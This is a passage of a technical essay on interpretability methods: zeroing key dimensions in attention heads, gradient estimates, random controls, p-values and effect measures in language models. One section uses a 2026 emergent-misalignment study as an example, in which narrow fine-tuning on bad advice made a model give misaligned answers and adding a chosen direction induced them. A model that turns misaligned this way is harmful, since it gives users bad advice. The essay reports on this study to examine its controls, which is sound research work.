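where $\bar{k}_r$ is the average over the other keys the query can attend to. The sign should stay, because a large negative value means the dimension works against the sink, and zeroing it would strengthen the sink.

### Gradients and brute force

A gradient gives the rate at which an outcome, such as A's attention weight, changes with each key number. Multiplying the gradient by the change made by zeroing that number estimates the effect on the outcome, and a single backward pass provides the gradients for all dimensions. In the example, the estimates are inexact but rank the dimensions correctly. The estimate for dimension 1 is zero because the gradients of the attention weight with respect to the scores in a row sum to zero.

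The gradient estimate becomes unreliable when softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already has nearly all the weight. For example, a sink that scores 10 points above its only competitor has a weight of 0.99995. If one dimension contributes 12 points to the sink's score, the gradient estimate is that zeroing it in the sink's key will lower the weight by 0.0005. Zeroing it actually puts the sink 2 points behind and lowers its weight to 0.12. Gradients are therefore least reliable for the strong sinks studied in many of these experiments.

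Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They replaced whole query and key vectors with ones from a different prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to single dimensions. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. They also describe a false negative that the correction doesn't remove, which occurs when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then hide a larger total effect. They recommend using gradients to make a shortlist and then checking each candidate by direct intervention.

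The alternative is to skip the shortlist and zero every dimension in turn. This is impractical for individual neurons at individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such neuron-token pairs in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. There are far fewer key dimensions. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, each with two sets of keys of 64 dimensions, so zeroing each dimension at all positions at once takes 3,072 runs per text. If the outcome is the attention pattern in the edited layer, no reruns are needed, because the formula in the previous section gives the new attention weights.

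Brute force measures the effect of each single edit correctly but can still rank the dimensions badly. If two dimensions each give a sink an ample lead, zeroing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant, as in the earlier example of two contributions of 5 points. Redundancy between tokens has a similar effect if the experimenter measures the head's output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that gives half its attention to each of two tokens with the same value vector. Removing either token's score moves its attention to the other token and leaves the output unchanged, while removing both scores changes it. They prove that the gradient also becomes small in such cases, so brute force and gradients would both rank the dimensions behind those scores near the bottom.

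Dimensions can also cancel each other. If one dimension adds 5 to A's score and another subtracts 5, each has a large effect alone, but zeroing both does nothing. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Adaptive Channel Elimination for KV Cache Compression*, write out the total squared error in the scores (before division by $\sqrt{d}$) from deleting a set $D$ of dimensions:

$$\sum_{r\in D}\lVert q_r\rVert^2\lVert k_r\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{r\in D}\;\sum_{u\in D,\,u\neq r}(q_r\cdot q_u)(k_r\cdot k_u)$$

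Ranking dimensions separately uses only the first sum. Tong and colleagues add dimensions to the set one at a time and update the second sum at each step. This reduced the error by 30 to 40 per cent in the shallowest and deepest layers compared with the method of Xu and colleagues. The model's performance improved much less, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaging 40.50 on the long-text tasks after half the key dimensions were deleted, against 40.30 with the separate ranking. Both methods measure error in the scores before softmax, so they count the loss of a constant dimension as a large error. Subtracting the average key from every key first would prevent that.

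### High-contribution dimensions in Qwen2.5-0.5B

Sun and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most detailed test of a contribution ranking. They studied forms of attention that use less compute by replacing the exponential in softmax with a formula that avoids comparing every pair of tokens, but this replacement introduces errors.

They computed contribution scores on 40 short prompts and sorted each head's dimensions by score. Within the top quarter, they looked for jumps in the score of at least a factor of 1.5, and kept those that also appeared in at least 90 per cent of 1,000 random resamplings of the prompts. They then selected every dimension above the lowest remaining jump. If a head had no jump that qualified, they used the best-supported cut anyway, so every head has at least one "high-contribution" dimension whether or not any stands out. In the 42 heads of layers 4, 12 and 20, this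 selected 147 of 2,688 dimensions, or 5.5 per cent. The sample is less varied than it appears, because seven query heads share each set of keys, so the 42 heads use only six sets, with 384 key dimensions in total.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so one can approximate some dimensions and keep the others exact. Sun and colleagues did this with four published methods on 16 passages of 4,096 tokens from WikiText-2. They divided the resulting error in the heads' outputs by the error from approximating all the dimensions. For comparison, they repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of dimensions, using random numbers from a normal distribution in place of the queries and keys.

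| Error retained (%) | Performer | SpectraFormer | DiJiang | TaylorShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries and keys | 37.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Gaussian stand-ins | 4.7 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 13.6 |

A separate control on the real queries and keys used 1,000 random subsets of the remaining dimensions, each with as many dimensions as the selected set. For all four methods, every random subset retained less error than the selected set. This gives a p-value of 1/1,001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws. However, the random subsets were not matched to the selected set by the size of their contributions.

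The evidence that these dimensions matter for the approximation is strong, but Sun and colleagues never zeroed them, which is a different intervention from approximating them. Suppose the selected dimensions contribute 7 to one token's score and 6 to another's. Softmax turns this difference of 1 into a factor of 2.7 between their weights. The polynomial $1 + s + s^2/2$, a common substitute for the exponential, gives 32.5 and 25, a factor of only 1.3. If the contributions were 1 and 0, it would give a factor of 2.5, close to the exact 2.7. The 6 points that both tokens share therefore cause most of the error, although they have no effect on exact softmax. Zeroing the dimensions would reduce the factor to 1 in either case. A large retained error could therefore come partly from a shared component that zeroing the dimensions in all keys wouldn't reveal. The percentages also aren't shares of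 a whole, because errors from different dimensions aren't additive, so the other 94.5 per cent of dimensions might retain a large error too.

In the first head of layer 4, dimensions 26 and 58 together supplied 46 to 49 per cent of the total contribution for texts of 128 to 4,096 tokens, compared with 3 per cent under an even split. Their numbers differ by 32, half the head's 64 dimensions, so in the usual implementation of RoPE they form one rotating pair. Dimensions 7 and 39, also in the top five, differ by 32 as well. The pair of 26 and 58 is among the slower ones, in which a component shared by all keys nearly cancels, so some of its measured contribution may have no effect on attention.

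In GPT-2 Medium, contributions are also very uneven but spread over more dimensions, as Sun and colleagues show for one head. They report no retained-error figures for that model, so the error test covers only three layers of one small model.

### Rogue dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied the 768-number vectors that represent each token between the layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They ranked the dimensions by how much each contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens, then zeroed the top ones, most of which turned out to matter little. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare such vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it splits into one term per dimension, like an attention score. A single dimension supplied 99.6 per cent of the average similarity in layer 11 of XLNet, and three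 supplied 97 per cent in GPT-2's final layer. They called these "rogue dimensions".

They then zeroed each dimension separately in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the dimensions that dominated similarity changed the predictions very slightly. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but much less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

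A dimension can dominate the cosine similarity of XLNet's vectors without much affecting its predictions, because XLNet doesn't use that similarity to make them. Without its top dimension, XLNet's final layer gave similarities that accounted for only 2.8 per cent of the variation in the original ones. A large constant, as with dimension 1 in the example, doesn't fully explain this. The dimension must have varied a great deal between tokens, so ranking by variation would have picked it too. The contribution score is safer in this respect because it averages products that the head actually computes.

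### Ranking and testing on the same text

Even a well-chosen ranking can mislead if the experimenter uses the same text to rank the dimensions and to test them. Suppose all 64 dimensions in a head have the same true effect, and measurements on a small sample of text add independent, normally distributed errors. The largest of the 64 measured effects will on average be about 2.3 standard errors too high. Testing that dimension again on the same sample reproduces the error, so the dimension seems to matter more than the others. Comparing it with random dimensions doesn't help, because the experimenter didn't select those for their high measurements.

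*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) called this double dipping. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, selects a brain region because it responds more strongly in condition A than in condition D, then compares conditions A and B, whose true difference is zero. When the same data are used for the selection and the comparison, the difference between A and B appears significant at p < 0.01. Selecting the region with independent data removes this distortion.

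Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, consider selection justified if, when there is no real effect, the test result is statistically independent of the selection criterion. Choosing dimensions by brute-force ablation on the test text clearly fails this condition, because the ranking and the test measure the same thing. Choosing them by gradients on the same text is nearly as bad. Key size is less directly tied to the outcome, but an unusual token can increase both a dimension's size and its measured effect.

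Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using one part of the data for selection and another for testing. Each document should go entirely into one part, because the keys within a document depend on one another. The first part should also be used to choose how many dimensions to zero and which ranking to use, since trying several options and reporting the best is another form of selection.

Sun and colleagues ranked dimensions on short prompts and tested them on passages from WikiText-2. In the one head where they checked, scores from the ranking prompts and from new texts had a rank correlation of 0.991, and the same five dimensions scored highest in both, so ranking and testing on the same text would probably have made little difference there. But the contribution score averages over a huge number of token pairs, and effects measured on a handful of prompts could be much less stable.

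Queries may also differ on new documents. Tong and colleagues observed that the query dimensions with the largest averages also vary the most, and that queries can change considerably once a model starts generating text. A ranking based on the prompt can therefore miss dimensions that become important later. To avoid deleting these, they keep unusually large key dimensions, even if the queries seen so far make little use of them.

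## What a random control can and cannot show

Zeroing almost any part of a network changes something, so an effect alone doesn't show that the zeroed part was special. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the effect with that of a random control, though in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rather than in its keys. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7 per cent of test prompts. Removing a chosen subspace of at most four dimensions at each of three layers during the fine-tuning reduced this to zero. But a residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions, and removing any subspace does some damage. Nadaf's null hypothesis is therefore that removing a random subspace of the same rank (number of dimensions) has as much effect as removing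 the chosen one. Removing the random subspace left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

The null hypothesis is that zeroing the $k$ chosen key dimensions changes the attention pattern no more than zeroing $k$ key dimensions drawn at random from the same head.

### The test, step by step

1. Divide the documents into a ranking part and a test part. Decide in advance how many dimensions to zero, in which keys, at which stage of the computation, and how to measure the change.
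2. Rank the head's dimensions on the ranking part and choose the top $k$.
3. Zero those $k$ dimensions together on the test part and measure the average change in attention.
4. Draw $k$ dimensions at random from the same head, zero them in the same way on the same test documents, and measure again. Repeat this $N$ times.
5. Count the draws that change attention at least as much as the targeted edit did. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$.
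6. Report the targeted change, its uncertainty across documents, and the whole distribution of random changes.

The 1 in the numerator is there because, under the null hypothesis, the targeted set is just one more random draw.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* follows nearly the same procedure for whole heads. It ranks the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on half of its copying examples and tests the top five on the other half. Zeroing one of these five heads lowers the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average is 0.029 nats, and the middle 90 per cent of sets fall between −0.033 and 0.113. No random set reaches 0.412, so the p-value is 1/1,001.

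The random sets of heads require no extra computation, because each figure is an average of five effects measured one head at a time. Averaging individual effects is risky for key dimensions, because zeroing two together can remove a sink that remains when either is zeroed alone. Each random set of key dimensions therefore needs its own test, with all its dimensions zeroed together.

Zeroing the five heads harmed copying more than zeroing random heads did, but this didn't show that the five were specialised for copying. Zeroing them also harmed predictions on arithmetic problems. The harm to copying was greater by 0.139 nats, and random sets of heads matched or exceeded that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger repeat, committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Similarly, a key dimension could matter more than most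 dimensions for every pattern the head produces, rather than for the pattern under study in particular.

### How many draws, and how often they hit

With $N$ draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, and many studies report that value. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) reports ten tests of whether model vectors encode the emotional tone of sentences. All ten gave a p-value of 0.00498, or 1/201, because in each test none of the 200 random relabellings matched the real result. Such a p-value doesn't show whether the real result beat the best random one narrowly or by a wide margin.

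The number of draws also determines whether the control is likely to include the dimensions that matter. Suppose three of a head's 128 key dimensions are critical, in the sense that zeroing any one of them destroys the attention pattern. The chance that five random dimensions include at least one of the three is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{123}{3}}{\binom{128}{3}} = 1 - \frac{123 \cdot 122 \cdot 121}{128 \cdot 127 \cdot 126} \approx 0.114$$

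About 11 per cent of draws therefore hit a critical dimension, while only about one in 34,000 includes all three.

| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value | Chance that no draw hits a critical dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 30% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | practically zero |

An average over the draws would hide these hits. If the one draw in nine that is a hit lowers a sink's attention weight from 0.9 to 0.1 and the others do nothing, the average fall is about 0.09, which looks like a weak effect of random dimensions in general. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile can hide hits too. With only one critical dimension, 3.9 per cent of draws include it, and the range leaves them all out.

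Hits also limit how low the p-value can go, even with more draws. If the targeted set contains one of the three critical dimensions and four useless ones, about 11 per cent of random sets also contain a critical dimension and do at least as well. The p-value therefore stays near 0.11 however large $N$ is, even though the ranking has found a dimension that matters.

Random draws are unnecessary when testing a single dimension. If a head has 64 key dimensions, an experimenter can zero each in turn and report where the chosen one ranks. The p-value from this ranking can't be below 1/64, or about 0.016. Such a head has 2,016 pairs of dimensions, which is still few enough to try them all.

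Testing many heads requires many more draws. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, about 51 of the 1,024 heads would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A head can then pass only if it is tested with at least 20,479 draws.

More test documents or training runs don't substitute for testing more random subspaces. Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds but used the same random subspace each time. The control therefore shows that this subspace did nothing, but not how much results vary across random subspaces.

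### Seven kinds of control

| Control edit | What it shares with the targeted edit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random dimensions from the whole head | Head and number of dimensions | Usually a smaller change to the key |
| Random dimensions from the remainder | Head and number of dimensions | The p-value is no longer exact |
| The smallest dimensions | Head and number of dimensions | Almost certain to do little |
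| Size-matched edit | Length of the change to the key | Hard to build without adding noise |
| Random directions | Head and number of directions | Removes a little of everything in every draw |
| The same dimensions in another head | Number and position in the vector | The other head may hardly use them |
| Keeping only the chosen dimensions | Head and choice of dimensions | Tests sufficiency, and needs a random control of its own |

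The controls in the first two rows are similar but test different claims. Drawing random subsets from the whole head tests whether the ranking beats chance. If the draws come only from the remainder, meaning the dimensions that were not chosen, the control tests whether the chosen dimensions matter more than the others, however they were found. Using the remainder to test the ranking would produce too many false positives. Suppose only one of 128 dimensions has any effect, and someone picks five at random. The five include that dimension 3.9 per cent of the time, and then no draw from the remainder can have any effect. With 1,000 draws, a random choice would therefore get a p-value of 0.001 about 39 times as often as it should. Drawing from the whole head avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues drew their 1,000 subsets in Qwen2.5-0.5B from the remainder.

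Some experiments on massive values compare zeroing the largest dimensions with zeroing the smallest, which is the weakest comparison. It shows that the outcome depends on something associated with size, but zeroing ordinary dimensions might have as much effect as zeroing the largest ones.

Removing random directions and zeroing random dimensions take away the same amount on average, but the loss is distributed differently across draws. If a head has 128 dimensions and only one is critical, zeroing five random dimensions removes it completely in 3.9 per cent of draws and leaves it intact in the rest. Removing a random five-dimensional subspace typically takes away about 3.9 per cent of the critical dimension's squared length. If softmax is saturated, that small loss may have no visible effect, so removing random directions can look harmless even when zeroing random dimensions would occasionally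 destroy the attention pattern.

Using the same dimensions in another head as a control makes little sense in a model without RoPE, because their numbering is arbitrary. With RoPE, dimensions with the same number usually rotate at the same speed in every head, so the control holds speed constant. Chiang and Yogatama's results for fast and slow dimensions showed that speed can matter a lot. If the targeted dimensions are all slow, random draws from the whole head will mostly be faster, and the test may detect only the difference in speed. A better control would draw whole pairs of similar speed from the same head.

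A random control can also match the chosen set on other properties. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) matches its random sets of features to the chosen set in size, distribution across layers, and eligibility for selection. In the GPT-2 study, matching by layer raised the average effect of the random control from 0.029 to 0.051 nats, probably because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where heads tend to matter more on this task.

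Testing whether five of 128 dimensions are sufficient means zeroing the other 123, which usually shrinks the differences between scores and flattens attention. The fair comparison is with keeping five random dimensions, because almost any small set would look inadequate compared with the unedited model.

### Large dimensions have a head start

Researchers usually choose dimensions because their values are large, so zeroing the same number of random dimensions usually changes the key much less. Suppose five of a key's 128 numbers are 10 and the others are 1. The squared length of the key is 623, and zeroing the five large numbers removes 500 of it, or 80 per cent. In 82 per cent of random draws, the control includes none of those five and removes only 5, or 0.8 per cent. The targeted edit then moves the key ten times as far as the control. If the query numbers are of similar size in all dimensions,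 and the key numbers vary from token to token in proportion to their size, the targeted edit will also change the differences between attention scores about ten times as much. It would have this larger effect even if its dimensions carried no particular feature.

A random control doesn't always need to match the chosen dimensions in size. If the claim is only that a few dimensions produce most of a head's attention pattern, a control matched for number is enough, because those dimensions produce the pattern by being large. The claim that they carry a special signal needs a size-matched control, to rule out that any change of that size would have had the same effect.

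Nadaf acknowledges this problem. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream contains on average only 0.08 per cent of the stream's squared length, while the chosen subspace contained much more. The control therefore couldn't show whether the effect was specific to this subspace or would occur with any subspace the model uses heavily. In a second experiment, adding a vector along the chosen direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 per cent of cases, while a random vector of the same length produced none at the same strength. This is better evidence that the direction itself matters, although this experiment added a signal and the first removed one.

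Zhao's directions had a similar advantage. The direction that best predicted the sentences' scores accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 per cent of the variance in the models' vectors. Random directions accounted for 0.049 to 0.259 per cent on average, so the predictive direction accounted for at least six times as much in every model.

The easiest way to make a size-matched control for keys is to weaken the targeted edit. In the example, shrinking the five large dimensions by 10 per cent moves the key exactly as far as zeroing five ordinary ones. Zeroing more of the ordinary dimensions can't match the full edit, because all 123 of them together have a squared length of only 123. Another option is to add a random vector with the same length as the targeted change. If it is added after RoPE, it has to differ from token to token, much as the targeted change does, because a vector that is the same for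 every key would cancel in the softmax.

The right measure of size isn't obvious either. Length includes any constant shared by all keys, so it would be better to subtract each dimension's average across keys before matching. Matching the change in the differences between scores would go too far, because these differences determine the attention pattern. A control that matched them closely would have nearly the same effect as the targeted edit by construction.

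*DV-Lens* (2026), which edits columns of language models' weight matrices, matches each targeted edit with a random one whose size differs by at most 2.5 per cent. The targeted edits succeeded 30.82 per cent of the time and the random ones 3.13 per cent, so size accounts for little of the effect there. Each targeted edit had only one random draw, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary with other draws.

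Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several controls in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, to find the features active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after written reasoning. Removing these shared features made the model much less likely to give its original answer. Removing random features active in only one of the two cases had almost no effect. The same was true of features active only in the direct answer, even when the researchers matched the length of the removed vector. Removing the same number of the largest features had only a slightly greater effect than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues infer that sharing matters about as much as size. But the shared features might be most of the largest ones, so it would help to know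 how much the two sets overlap.

### When the random edit does more harm

A random control can also do far more damage than the targeted edit. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second layer's head gives this bracket at least 98 per cent of its attention, compared with about 1.3 per cent if attention were spread evenly.

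The researchers fitted a probe to the 64-dimensional residual stream to estimate how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. They then removed the subspace the probe uses and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same rank.

| Rank removed | Accuracy lost, probe's subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.197 ± 0.169 |
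| 4 | 0.006 ± 0.017 | 0.301 ± 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.015 ± 0.028 | 0.485 ± 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.316 ± 0.447 | 0.625 ± 0.262 |
| 32 | 0.458 ± 0.458 | 0.751 ± 0.220 |

At rank 8, the random subspace did about 32 times as much damage as the probe's. The probe can read nesting distance from its eight dimensions, but the model's next-bracket predictions hardly depend on them there. The control shows that this subspace matters far less than a random one of the same size, whereas the loss of 0.015 alone would only have suggested a small effect. The same kind of control was nearly harmless in Nadaf's experiment, where four random dimensions were a tiny part of a 5,120-dimensional stream. Here eight random dimensions are an eighth of the model's total, so a random edit can't be assumed to be harmless.

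At higher ranks, the average loss isn't enough to describe the results because the spread is large. At rank 32, the probe's subspace has a mean loss of 0.458 and a spread of 0.458. If the spread is a standard deviation, half the runs losing 0.916 and the other half losing nothing would produce these figures, so there might be no run with a loss near the mean.

Sharma and colleagues then made a related edit inside the second layer's head. They multiplied the probe's directions by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to find the corresponding subspaces of the queries and keys, removed those subspaces, and recomputed attention. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 at rank 8 and by 0.890 at rank 32. Removing the subspace from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping the subspace and removing everything else was harmful too. They conclude that these directions are necessary but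 not sufficient for the attention pattern.

They report no random control for this edit. A rough calculation suggests the effect is larger than chance would produce. If all the wrong brackets score equally, attention of 0.98 on the correct one means it leads by about 8.2 points, and for attention to fall by 0.778, that lead must shrink by 64 per cent. Removing separate random eight-dimensional subspaces from the queries and the keys would remove 23 per cent of the lead on average, leaving attention near 0.88.

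This comparison favors the claim too much, however. $W_K$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so even random residual directions tend to end up near the directions in which keys are largest. The proper control would multiply random rank-8 subspaces of the residual stream by the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, then remove the results from the queries and keys. If that also cut attention by about 0.78, the probe's directions would not be special.

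The two experiments don't contradict each other either. The researchers fitted the probe to the final layer's output, and removing its subspace there can't affect attention that has already happened. The key edit also removes more than the probe's information, because other parts of the residual stream contribute to the same directions in the keys. The edit shows that this part of key space matters for attention, but it doesn't show that nesting distance is the reason.

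A third experiment blocked attention to the correct bracket, which lowered accuracy by 0.967 in models trained on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to a random bracket lowered it by 0.014. This control matches the number of blocked connections but not their attention weight. The correct bracket received about 98 per cent of the attention, so blocking a random one removed very little. No control could match that weight, because no other connection carries as much. The large drop still shows that accuracy depends on this connection, but the small effect of the random control adds little to the evidence.

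### One effect, several ratios

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports an effect whose apparent strength depends heavily on the control. They found five heads in early layers of GPT-2 small that write the current token's position into the residual stream in new directions. Removing a 20-dimensional subspace containing this signal from the five heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats per token, or about a 1.2 per cent fall in the probability of the correct next token. The rise was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028 nats.

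Adler and colleagues compared this with two controls. Removing the same subspace from other heads in the same early part of the model raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing a random 20-dimensional subspace raised it by 0.0011. Their reported "38× specificity ratio" uses the first control, and the ratio is about 11 with the second.

The first control was likely to give a very small number, because the researchers chose heads that don't write into this subspace, so removing the subspace from them removes little. This control is a useful check that the subspace matters only where the five heads use it, but a poor measure of how strong the effect is.

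The random subspace also doesn't match the position subspace in how much variance it contains. The position subspace contains 88 per cent of the variance in the five heads' combined output, while a random 20-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream contains on average 20/768, or 2.6 per cent. If the random edit applied to the same heads, the targeted edit removed about 34 times as much variance but raised the loss only 11 times as much, which is about a third as much per unit of variance removed. This doesn't show that the position signal is unimportant, because loss need not grow in proportion to variance, and Adler and colleagues give a single figure for the random subspace, with no spread. But the same 0.0117 nats can give a ratio of 38, 11 or about one third, depending on the comparison.

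Ratios are unstable when the control effect is close to zero. Because of rounding alone, the control effect of 0.0003 could be anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.00035, which would put the first ratio anywhere from about 33 to 47. Differences are more stable. Subtracting one control leaves an effect of 0.0106 nats, and subtracting the other leaves 0.0114. Nadaf's rule is to report a ratio only if the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, which requires several random draws.

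## Measuring the effect, from attention weights to model output

Zeroing a key dimension changes a head's attention scores, and the change can carry through to its attention pattern, its output, later layers and the model's predictions. An experimenter can measure the effect at any of these stages, but a large effect at one stage can vanish at the next.

### Scores, weights and divergences

In the earlier four-dimensional example, zeroing dimension 2 in all three keys changes the scores of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1. Their attention weights change from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Zeroing several dimensions changes each token's score by the sum of the individual changes, but these changes affect attention only if they differ between tokens.

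The attention weight on a chosen token is easier to interpret. Here A's weight falls by 0.28. This is usually the relevant measure for a sink, but it misses changes in how weight is divided among the other tokens. It also barely changes when the token's score stays far above the others. If a sink leads its only competitor by 20 points, halving that lead lowers its weight by 0.00005.

Two common measures compare whole patterns. For an original row $a$ and an edited row $a'$, total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

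$$\mathrm{TV}(a,a')=\tfrac12\sum_j|a_j-a'_j|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,a')=\sum_j a_j\log\frac{a_j}{a'_j}$$

Total variation is the share of attention that moves, so it lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.28. KL divergence depends on the ratios of the weights and has no upper limit. It is 0.18 nats in the example, or 0.22 with the two patterns swapped. The order matters much more for a strong sink. If a sink's weight falls from 0.9999 to 0.9 and one other token gains the difference, KL is 0.10 with the original pattern first and 0.60 with the edited pattern first. A KL figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers give the order.

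### When the pattern changes and the output doesn't

The head's output is the average of the value vectors under the attention weights, so an edit that affects only the keys changes it by

$$\Delta o_i=\sum_j (a'_{ij}-a_{ij})\,v_j$$

If all the value vectors are equal, the head's output doesn't change, however much the attention weights do. More generally, the output changes by at most the total variation times the largest distance between any two value vectors. In the following made-up cases, each value is a single number.

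| Weights before | Weights after | Values | Total variation | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.28 | 2.02, 2.03 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.01, −0.01, 1 | 0.30 | 0.103, 0.097 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0, 20, 0 | 0.02 | 0.2, 0.6 |

The first edit moves a lot of attention between similar value vectors, and the second moves a lot between tiny ones, so neither changes the output much. The third moves only 2 per cent of the attention but triples the output. Ranking the edits by their effect on the attention pattern would therefore almost reverse their ranking by effect on the output.

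### Logits, loss and accuracy

A language model outputs a logit, or unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Next-token loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. Averaging over a whole text can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If an edit raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in a hundred and doesn't change it on the others, the average rises by only 0.005 nats.

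Accuracy on a task is cruder still, because it changes only when the top answer does. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) therefore uses the logit difference between two candidate answers. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" can shrink steadily while accuracy stays the same.

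A large change in the logits can also leave a task score nearly unchanged. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer that takes gene activity in cells as input, and ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known gene regulation. Zeroing the top heads changed the logits 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads. But zeroing the top 20 only lowered a score for predicting which genes respond to an experiment from 0.704 to 0.703, while zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

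Some of his null results may have a simpler explanation. An edit can only change a score that is measured after it in the computation. The unedited score of 0.704 is the same as the one he reports for the attention weights of layer 13. If he took the score from that layer, no edit in a later layer could have changed it, and zeroing all 18 heads of layer 14 did leave it at exactly 0.704.

### Measuring pattern and behaviour together

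In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both the attention pattern and the model's answer for the same edit. They gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words. Each model had to name the affected position or answer "none". They then studied 32 middle-layer heads in each model that influence whether it reports a position at all.

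The added vector changes the keys and, by the end of the prompt, the query as well. If $k_t$ is token $t$'s key without the added vector, $q'$ is the query with it, and $\Delta$ marks the change it causes, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_t=\frac{\Delta k_t\cdot q' + k_t\cdot\Delta q}{\sqrt d}$$

Zou and colleagues subtracted either the key term, $\Delta k_t\cdot q'$, or the query term, $k_t\cdot\Delta q$, each divided by $\sqrt d$, from the attention scores. They first measured the KL divergence between the resulting attention pattern and the unedited one. The table covers the 100 concepts that each model located well.

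| Model | KL, query term removed | KL, key term removed | Correct, unedited | Correct, query term removed | Correct, key term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.035 | 0.158 | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.041 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.121 | 0.398 | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% |

Removing the key term changed the attention pattern more than removing the other term did in every model, and also for 100 concepts that the models located poorly. The KL divergence was 3.1 to 7.1 times as large. Removing the key term also reduced accuracy more every time, so the key term matters more for both the attention pattern and the model's behaviour.

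Measurements of attention and accuracy agree much less on the size of the effect. Removing the query term in Gemma changed attention about three times as much as removing the key term in Llama, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 in Llama. A KL of 0.1 in one model's heads therefore can't be used to predict the loss of accuracy in another model.

The size of the score change was also a poor guide. Over the full prompt the two terms were of similar size, but the query term was spread over roughly 84 to 93 positions. The split also slightly favours the key term, because that term includes the product of the two changes, $\Delta k_t\cdot\Delta q$. This product isn't negligible in Gemma, where the query changed by about a quarter of its length. The experiment removes changes caused by an added vector, not chosen key dimensions, so it's more an example of how to measure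 an ablation than evidence about sparse keys.

### The edited head and the rest of the model

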